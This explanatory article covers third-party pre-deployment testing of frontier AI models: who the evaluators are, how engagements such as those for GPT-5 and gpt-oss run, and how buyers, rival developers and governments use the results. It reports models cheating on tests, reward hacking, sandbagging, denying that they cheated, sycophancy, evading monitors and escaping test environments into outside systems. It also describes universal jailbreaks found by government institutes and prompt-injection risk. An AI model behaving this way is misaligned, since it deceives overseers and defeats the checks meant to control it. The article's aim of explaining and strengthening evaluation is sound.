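# Third-party pre-deployment evaluation of frontier AI models: who relies on it, on what terms, and what its suspension does to trust

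## What third-party pre-deployment evaluation is and how one is carried out

Third-party pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model, before its release, by an organisation other than its developer. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. The evaluator may be a private company, a non-profit or a government body. Evaluators look for abilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, for gaps in the model's safeguards, and for tendencies such as deceiving the user. "Pre-deployment" usually means before customers or the public can use the model, though some writers also use it to mean before the developer's own staff start using the model widely.

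A third-party pre-deployment evaluation involves a developer, which builds the model and gives the evaluator access to it; an evaluator, which tests the model and reports the results; and relying parties, which act on the report but cannot repeat the tests. A relying party might be a bank choosing a model, a regulator, an insurer or a rival developer. Relying parties want assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim, provided by someone independent of whoever makes the claim. Much of the dispute about outside testing is over whether it can provide such assurance.

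### How it differs from internal testing, red teaming, audit and certification

Developers also test their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes two stages of internal work in its report on third-party assessments. First, the developer measures whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds mitigations and checks whether they reduce the risk enough. Outside evaluators can contribute at both stages, but in the Forum's account they complement the internal work rather than replace it.

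Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points, and either employees or outsiders can do it. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI describes red teaming as stress-testing particular safeguards and treats it as separate from its third-party assessments, while the Forum counts adversarial testing by outsiders as one kind of assessment.

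An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, and covers far more than one model. Illinois law separates audits from third-party risk assessments. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that one clause of the state's SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and another requires them to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law itself.

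Certification would go further still, because a certifier declares that a product meets a published standard. The Forum says that technical standards for frontier capability evaluations do not yet exist and that ways of accrediting assessors are at an early stage. Evaluators therefore report their findings on a frontier model without an agreed threshold for passing.

### What the tests look for

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. This effort, called elicitation, covers the wording of prompts, the tools the model may use, the time it may spend and sometimes extra training. Refusals can hide what a model can do, because a model that declines to write an attack program scores the same as one that cannot. Evaluators therefore often ask for a helpful-only version, trained to answer any request, or for a version with its filters switched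 off.

In safeguard tests, the protections are back on and the evaluator acts as an attacker, trying to get past the refusals, filters and monitors. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), long conversations that gradually wear down its limits, and chemical compounds written in an alternative notation. The Forum adds that safety training often changes behaviour only shallowly and leaves harmful capabilities accessible, which is a good reason to measure capability and safeguards separately.

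Behavioural tests examine what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Evaluators look for scheming (covertly pursuing aims other than the ones people set), sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test) and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it). The final answer may show no sign of these, so evaluators ask to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. But the chain of thought is also limited evidence. Apollo Research, an AI safety group with early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, found that the model said it was being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model may recognise tests less often, or it may just mention them less.

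### Who does the testing, and since when

Few organisations can do this work, and they specialise in different areas. OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, show what each one tested on o3, a model released in April 2025. SecureBio's entry in the table comes from OpenAI's account of GPT-5.

| Evaluator | Kind of body | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) | Non-profit | o3: general autonomous capability, reward hacking |
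| Apollo Research | AI safety group | o3: scheming, strategic deception |
| Irregular (then called Pattern Labs) | Company | o3: evading detection, simulated network attacks, exploiting vulnerabilities |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | GPT-5: virology, with its own Virology Capabilities Test |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Government | o3: cyber, chemical and biological, and autonomous capability; an early version of the safeguards |
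| US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI, now CAISSI) | Government | o3: cyber and biological capability |

Evaluators' fields overlap, most of all in cybersecurity. A system card is the report a developer issues with a model, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 has separate entries for cyber tests by Irregular, the American institute and the British institute. Not every developer uses outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute compared answers from three developers, one of which had commissioned no outside test of the model in question.

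OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also starts then, with a report on GPT-4 and Claude dated 17 March 2023. METR, then a team called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the models could copy themselves and gather resources without human help. The list has fifteen reports, the latest on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR wrote twelve in partnership with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, which METR tested without any company's involvement.

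Governments followed within the year. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. In August 2024 the American institute, housed at the federal standards agency NIST, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes also ran joint pre-deployment tests, according to NIST records. The British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in early 2025, and in June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary re-established the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

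In 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still relies on voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that it was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head.

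### OpenAI's three forms of outside assessment

OpenAI sorts its work with outsiders by what it asks them to do. In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own finding about one capability or risk. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI ran its tests and read the results, without rerunning the tests. In expert probing, specialists such as biologists work with the model on tasks from their field and fill in structured surveys about how much it helped.

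These correspond roughly to the Forum's more general scheme. A methodology review confirms work the developer has already done. An independent evaluation checks whether a different method supports the developer's conclusion. Expert probing mostly supplies knowledge the developer lacks in-house. The differences matter when reading a system card, because "external experts assessed the model" could describe any of these, and a biologist's survey answers are not a substitute for measuring a capability.

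### One engagement step by step: GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after a broad round of outside tests. Where there is little public information about that round, this section uses OpenAI's and METR's accounts of related models to describe the steps.

An evaluation begins with scoping, when the developer and evaluator agree on which risks to examine. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists autonomy over long tasks; scheming, deception and subversion of oversight; the feasibility of planning laboratory work; and offensive cybersecurity. The scope can change from one model to the next even with the same evaluator. METR's work on GPT-5 covered "lab sabotage", the risk that a model undermines the developer's own work. METR left most of that topic out of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, because it had found the boundaries hard to draw and thought a convincing assessment might need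 much deeper collaboration with the developer.

Evaluators then sign a non-disclosure agreement and agree to let OpenAI review what they publish about an unreleased model. OpenAI offers all its evaluators compensation, either money or free use of its models, and says this never depends on the result. Some decline, including METR, which accepts no compensation for its evaluations.

The evaluator next receives a checkpoint, a saved version of a model whose training may not be finished. Access is normally through an API, which lets the evaluator's programs send requests to the model while it stays on the developer's machines. Early checkpoints give the evaluator more time to test, but the released version may behave differently. For o3, OpenAI supplied early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. It told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator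 had to o3 was more than two weeks, the middle option on a scale from under one week to over five.

Evaluators need different model versions and kinds of access depending on what they are testing. For GPT-5, the cyber and biosafety testers worked with the model both with and without its safety mitigations. Several other organisations could read the chain of thought directly, so they could spot sandbagging or scheming that the answers would not reveal. OpenAI also shared some of its own test results and, where an evaluator needed it, agreed not to retain the evaluator's data. Non-retention protects the evaluator's questions, which lose their value if they end up in training data.

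The test runs varied considerably. Irregular, for example, tested GPT-5 on its private set of challenges in evasion, network exploitation and vulnerability discovery, and combined the scores with a close reading of how the model approached them. GPT-5 planned and carried out multi-step attacks better than earlier models, but it sometimes identified the right path and failed to take it, or pursued simpler ideas that led nowhere. Irregular concluded in *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* that the model was not a dependable tool for attackers.

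METR was concerned with catastrophic loss of control, and its central measurement was the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. A low score could mean that the model is weak or that it is deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks for deliberate underperformance. METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely and also revealed many cases of cheating on the tasks. OpenAI also answered the questions in an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. The checklist is an odd tool for an independent test because it makes part of the evaluator's confidence depend on the developer's word, but an evaluator working through an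 API has few other ways to learn how a developer trained a model.

In biology, OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice materially closer to competent work. SecureBio's virology test served as a benchmark, and a panel of specialists used a helpful-only model on biological scenarios they had devised. The panel scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice, and noted where it gave real step-by-step help and where it only summarised.

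After testing the model, the evaluator drafts its findings, and the developer reviews the draft for confidential material and factual accuracy. METR says this review did not change any conclusions in its GPT-5 report. The findings then appear in the evaluator's own report and the developer's system card. Irregular's work, for example, takes up four pages of the GPT-5 card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it agrees on excerpts with evaluators and shows them its summaries before release, but has the final say on the card's content.

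That card refers to the models as "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that an outsider who wants to repeat a test therefore cannot tell which snapshot produced the published safety figures.

The last step is the release decision, which the developer makes. OpenAI, which is not bound by outside evaluations, says that they help inform its decision and supplement the tests it runs under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its danger thresholds.

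The procedure has stayed broadly the same. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness (the software through which a model works on a task) and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The model cheated so often that the result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating, and METR did not regard any of its estimates as robust. METR also said that no traditional pre-deployment evaluation could establish whether later models were simply learning to evade the developer's monitoring, because establishing this would require deep access to internal systems.

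### When outsiders check the method: gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also released in August 2025, was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Safeguards offer less protection on such a model because a determined user can train them away. OpenAI therefore retrained the model for dangerous tasks itself, to test whether a malicious actor could fine-tune it to the "High" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

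Few organisations outside the largest laboratories have the computing infrastructure and skills to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI instead invited METR and other reviewers to criticise its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini, then met the researchers to ask questions. According to METR (2025), recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional evaluations, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights.

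METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in biology protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA, so results on that test mattered a good deal. In response, OpenAI switched to a corrected version of the test, because the earlier one had overstated performance, and reran all the models on it. It also added protocols with deliberately planted errors to the training data to make the retrained model a stronger adversary. METR had also asked for refusal rates before and after the retraining, to distinguish refusal from inability.

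OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight. Of the urgent recommendations, METR judged five implemented and one, a call for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High", only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. The reviewers could therefore improve the measurement considerably, but they could not check whether the result met the threshold for "High".

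This kind of review also misses problems that appear only when someone runs the tests, such as errors in the code, as the Frontier Model Forum notes of methodology reviews in general. METR separately ran a capability evaluation of gpt-oss-120b, listed in its November progress report (METR, 2025), but did not repeat the malicious retraining. The public evidence for the worst-case result is OpenAI's experiment and the reviewers' opinion of its design.

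## Why customers and competing developers rely on outside tests

Unlike gpt-oss-120b, most frontier models cannot be downloaded. Customers buy access to them with the safeguards on and often with the model's reasoning hidden. Before release, customers and rival developers know little more than the developer tells them. These limits on what they can find out for themselves are the first reason for outside tests.

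### The information gap

A developer knows how it trained a model, which early versions misbehaved and how hard its staff tried to draw out dangerous abilities. It also makes money once the model goes on sale, and it decides when the test results are good enough. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", which she argued can bias the results and make them hard to generalise (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Two years later, much of the testing still took place inside the companies, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

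Outside tests are useful even when the developer is honest. Staff with a release date to meet may stop looking for problems once they have a reassuring answer, and a team testing its own model can overlook the same problems that it overlooked while building it.

Rerunning the tests is rarely practical for a buyer. It may require a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, from exact prompts to scoring rules. Capability tests may also need a helpful-only model, which ordinary customers cannot get. Evaluators also cannot publish everything. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible but would still withhold data on weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks. The buyer therefore has to trust someone, and the argument for trusting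 an outside evaluator over the developer is that the evaluator has no model to sell.

Developers' own figures are also hard to compare. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one developer reported whether its model solved a hacking challenge at least once in 30 attempts, while another allowed 12. Two companies could therefore publish very different scores for equally capable models. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²) and at least once in 30 attempts about 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰).

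### What an outside assessment can add

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) identifies three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. These reflect what developers want from outsiders, but they also help anyone relying on an assessment judge its value.

To confirm a developer's claim that its model falls just short of the threshold for autonomous AI research, an outsider might rerun the tests behind that claim with the same prompts and scoring. The Forum says that reruns often reveal coding errors, biased scoring or results that change with slight rewording. If a rerun is impractical, the outsider can review the method, as METR did for gpt-oss, or examine the whole argument from test results to release decision. The Forum tells reviewers to look for flaws such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

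A second method, such as METR's or Apollo's own tests, makes a result more robust. If a developer's written biology test and an outside team's attempt to get laboratory help from the model both suggest low risk, their agreement is stronger evidence than a second run of the written test, because the two methods are likely to fail in different ways.

When outside experts supplement a developer's own testing, a biosecurity specialist might help design a test for a danger that AI researchers would not have noticed. This improves the developer's internal work but gives customers the least direct assurance, because the specialist may never judge whether the developer's safety claim is true.

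ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's autumn 2026 agreements with four evaluators, which roughly fit the scheme. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is close to confirmation. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, so its work is mostly about robustness. Goodfire's work is closest to supplementation, because it will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. METR's two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, concern OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

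### What a customer can decide from a report

The French evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. A customer can read a report the same way, by asking which results would change its decisions about whether to adopt the model, which tasks to give it and what controls to put around it.

A firm that wants an AI agent to read incoming e-mail and issue refunds would worry mainly about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The start-up Gray Swan tests models from several developers for this. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, gives the probability of compromise across 15 attacks as 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini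 4 Argon. The firm could reject Nemotron for this job but still use it on documents its own staff wrote. Even with Gemini, it might want an employee to approve large refunds, because attackers can keep trying.

One good score is also weak evidence about a developer's other models or about other risks. In the same tracker, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward-hacking rate of 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan says it funds its own public assessments and controls the conclusions, though it has also developed safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

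Most pre-deployment reports are less useful for everyday purchasing. Irregular concluded that attackers could not depend on GPT-5, but an insurer cannot infer from this how often the model would miss an exclusion clause when summarising a policy. Results on catastrophic risk affect such a buyer mainly indirectly, for example if they lead a developer or government to restrict a model that the buyer's product depends on.

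A test of everyday reliability has to resemble everyday use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises evaluators to match the prompts, style of interaction and difficulty the model will meet in practice. In one of its examples, a hiring tool, an employer worried about overlooking strong candidates needs a different measure from one that mainly wants to screen out unqualified ones. Singapore's institute also discusses how to test the complete system, since a customer's own data, tools and filters can change the outcome. Customers therefore still need their own trials. Outside evaluators mainly contribute work that customers cannot do, such as measuring dangerous capabilities behind the safeguards.

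### How far buyers, banks and insurers rely on outside tests

The evidence that buyers act on evaluators' reports is weaker than the argument that they should. FS-ISAC, an information-sharing body for financial firms, published the *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) and a workbook for checking suppliers of generative AI. The guide's method relies on questionnaires, which help a bank ask every supplier the same questions, but the suppliers write the answers.

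*Third Party AI Risk Assessment*, by the consultancy RockCyber, tells reviewers to demand a document supporting each of a supplier's answers and to weigh important claims against evidence other than the supplier's marketing. It suggests third-party audit reports, penetration tests and published model cards. But developers write their own model cards, so a reviewer who follows this advice could still rely on the developer's account.

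Bank supervision may eventually increase demand for outside tests. Wolters Kluwer (2026), a compliance publisher, ranks third-party partnerships as a critical area for banks that use AI and points to how OCC 2026-13, guidance from the American bank supervisor, treats suppliers. But Wolters Kluwer also says that generative and agentic systems are excluded pending separate guidance, which leaves out the models that frontier evaluators test.

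Insurers have an interest in independent evidence because they pay when a risk has been misjudged. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company commented on draft sound practices from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The company noted that the draft already recognises "independent second-line assessment and third-line assurance", and asked for examples of the evidence expected where the risk justifies closer review. In a bank, the second line usually means risk and compliance staff and the third means internal audit, so a bank could meet a demand for this kind of independence with its own employees.

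The International Network, whose ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, makes the broadest claim for outside evaluators. It calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI" and expects businesses and governments to need them. These are a statement of principle and a prediction of demand, both from bodies that specialise in evaluation. None of this evidence documents a customer refusing a model, or an insurer refusing cover, because of what an evaluator found.

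### Why a competitor wants a common measure

Competitors have more specific reasons than customers to want outside tests, the first of which is comparability. If every developer tests only its own models, the one that tries hardest to elicit dangerous behaviour may publish the most alarming numbers. A shared measure removes that penalty for being thorough. The International Network wants the same scoring for every model but accepts that prompts may need to vary when testers are looking for the most a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may understate another's abilities.

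An evaluator that works with several developers can also give early warning, because developers use similar methods and a failure in one company's model may be a sign of trouble in another's. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models escaped test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. METR documented the first case with Redwood Research and then began investigating the second, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An outsider who has seen both cases can look for a common cause without either company opening its records to the other.

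A competitor also wants proof that others are equally restrained. Delaying a release or adding safeguards costs money, and a company is more likely to do so if it can see that its rivals are too. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on safety problems with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators. If those evaluators can report freely, each company gets better evidence of the other's restraint than a promise. For now the arrangement is voluntary and the companies still largely control what outsiders see, so the proof is only partial.

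### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise of 2025

The two companies had already tested each other's models directly in June and early July 2025. Each ran its own in-house safety tests, and both published their findings on 27 August. The models were already public, so this was third-party but not pre-deployment evaluation. The testers used APIs, and each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

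*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the same tests for comparison. In the largest part, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 acted as an auditor. Starting from 250 seed prompts, it played the user, invented the situation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A second Claude model graded the conversations without being told which model it was reading, and staff reviewed transcripts by hand.

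Anthropic found no model "egregiously misaligned". In these simulated settings, o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's best models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including advice on attacking sporting events, when their instructions encouraged cooperation. A simple direct request was usually enough to get this help. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user.

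The favourable result for o3 deserves some weight because Anthropic had no commercial reason to want it. But a different automated auditor, run 50 times on each model, did not show o3 to be more resistant to misuse than the Claude 4 models. Anthropic also used software built for Claude, in which tool commands appeared as ordinary text. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues think this complicates the results on deception and self-preservation but does not substantially change those on misuse or sycophancy.

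OpenAI (2025) ran four groups of tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own models.

| What OpenAI tested | How | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Following the right instructions | Hidden secrets to protect, and long conversations in which a user pushes against the system's instructions | Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, plus a maths-tutor test | o3 and o4-mini scored higher on the forbidden questions, but most of the gap came from grading errors |
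| Factual accuracy | Questions about people and other facts, with web browsing off | Claude models refused as much as 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 scenarios designed with Apollo, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; the two developers' models differed little overall |

The jailbreak result shows how a competitor's score can mislead. OpenAI's automatic grader often recorded a failure when a model steered a harmful request towards something legitimate instead of refusing, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. OpenAI found the errors by reading the answers and reported them, but a company that only wanted to win the comparison could have published the raw score.

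VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* considered what the results meant for business customers. Some of the results point to practical controls. In the maths-tutor test, where a model had to help a student without giving away the answer, GPT-4.1 did much better when OpenAI also put the rules in a developer message, a separate channel for whoever builds the product. All the models did very well on the factual questions once they could browse, so a customer worried about invented facts should probably connect the model to a search tool before switching suppliers.

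### What a rival can test and what a neutral evaluator can test

A rival developer brings tests that outsiders may never have seen, because, as Bowman and colleagues note, a significant part of the field's work takes place inside companies, which publish it late or not at all. A rival can also compare the model with its own models, and it knows how those went wrong. Anthropic had already seen Claude report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders and drift into quasi-spiritual language in very long conversations, so it looked for the same behaviour in OpenAI's models. It found both, though the spiritual language was less common. OpenAI said these unusual scenarios helped check its models outside the areas it prioritises. Neutral evaluators can narrow this advantage when developers release their tests, as Anthropic has done with SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can complete a harmful side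 task without a monitor noticing.

A developer can give a neutral evaluator things it is unlikely to give a competitor, such as an unreleased checkpoint or a helpful-only model. Even when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to test each other's models, their access to reasoning was uneven. OpenAI read and quoted Claude Opus 4's reasoning, but Anthropic could not run tests that depended on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. This limited Anthropic's testing, because o3's reasoning was typically explicit when it planned to lie. Government institutes can also test in classified areas where developers may lack the data or expertise. An evaluator that tests many companies' models also has reason to build software that treats them equally, and OpenAI described the American and British institutes as especially valuable for this kind of standardisation.

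Cross-testing also depends on goodwill between companies that compete for the same customers. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, still hoped that such tests would become regular practice. But the report he co-wrote said closely coordinated exercises would probably remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising, and it suggested that publishing evaluation materials would scale better.

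Cross-testing came up again in September 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported that the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models through an API and keep none of the data. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that they had dropped the deal after reaching the contract stage. Rai's account is based on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, whose headline puts the near-agreement in the past. The accounts conflict on whether talks were still under way, but none of them reports a signed agreement. The proposal covered only models already on sale, so even a completed deal would not have let either company test the other's models before release.

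## Why governments want testing done by or for them

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic under their proposed deal, government institutes examine models before release, often with the safeguards off, and have no rival product to sell. But most have no legal right to see a model, and a developer can release it regardless of what the institutes find. Supporters of public testing therefore want the institutes to keep doing the technical work and a public body to have the power to act on the results.

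### Secret knowledge and public money

To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and governments keep some of those details secret. An evaluator without security clearance has to write a substitute test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for this. Its safety text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an example method.

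The American institute, CAISI (now CAISSI), has agreements with developers that support testing in classified environments (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Evaluators from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Developers also value this expertise. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits governments with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how).

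A public institute also gets its budget from taxpayers, so it doesn't risk losing a client when it reports bad news. But it can still have other conflicts of interest. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country, or wants its own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, may not welcome a finding that a leading model is dangerous.

### What the institutes have found

The most detailed public account of the American and British institutes' work concerns Claude's safeguards. In the year to September 2025, the institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which spot and block jailbreaks. They tested some models, such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before release, and found weaknesses both before and after deployment.

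Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and improved its detection systems in response to others. One was a sophisticated universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic decided that patching it would not be enough, so it restructured its safeguard architecture. The testers also built an automated system that refined a weak attack into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published its account.

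This is the developer's own account, and it doesn't give the number of weaknesses or measure how much harder the classifiers became to beat. But a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own safeguards, and a redesign is a lot of work for a trivial finding. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* similarly credits the two institutes with "concrete improvements" to its systems, after work on capability assessments and safeguards against biological misuse, but does not describe the improvements.

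The British institute, UK AISI, has produced the more striking results on hacking ability. It judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, to be the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. The model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer rated GPT-5.5 roughly level with, or slightly behind, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at carrying out attacks.

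The two companies handled this ability differently. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity partners. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for those safeguards after six hours of expert effort.

OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. UK AISI could not verify this on the final configuration. OpenAI may well have been right, and it also monitored users and banned suspicious accounts, but the public evidence that the repair worked came from OpenAI and those testers.

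In July 2026, UK AISI also reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A high cyber score could therefore partly reflect cheating. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it had later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release.

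### The case for a power to act

The GPT-5.5 episode is probably the best argument for giving public testers legal authority. UK AISI could tell OpenAI about the jailbreak, but it could not make OpenAI wait until someone had checked the fix. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that outside testing has limited use when the testers cannot verify the final product and the company has no duty to listen to them. He objected that OpenAI alone decided whether GPT-5.5 was safe enough, though he did not claim that the model was dangerous.

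A regulator with the power to delay a release would still need a standard to apply. A result of six hours of expert work might be alarming for a model that can attack a corporate network but tolerable for one that can't. Nobody has agreed a pass mark for frontier models, so the regulator would have to set one or decide case by case, and its legal power wouldn't make that judgement any easier.

### Too few staff

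Public institutes compete for specialists with the companies they test. The American institute has a much smaller budget than the British one and has struggled to keep a leader. Chris Fall resigned as its head in July after three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

The European Union has similar difficulties. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter think the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has skilled but few staff. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. A later report by the group Pour Demain also found the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

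The drafters proposed copying Britain to address the shortage of technical staff. UK AISI sent its own head-hunters to California to meet candidates, hired quickly, and paid technical staff well above normal government rates. It recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The shortage therefore seems to be largely a matter of money and hiring rules, which governments control. Governments can also have outsiders do the testing to a public standard, as the EU mostly does.

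### Political direction

A government can change what its institute looks for. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, he also gave it new priorities, including American competitiveness and threats from foreign AI. He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

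The technical work survived. Anthropic's account of the classifier tests came out three months later, and by May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But political control has since tightened. In October 2026 The Information reported a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official said the move was meant to fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Working closer to decisions may give the officials more influence over them, but it may also make it harder to publish results that embarrass the administration.

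Several governments test models, so one government cannot suppress every finding for political reasons, as long as the others can get the models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science helps by developing common methods, which make it easier for one institute to use another's results.

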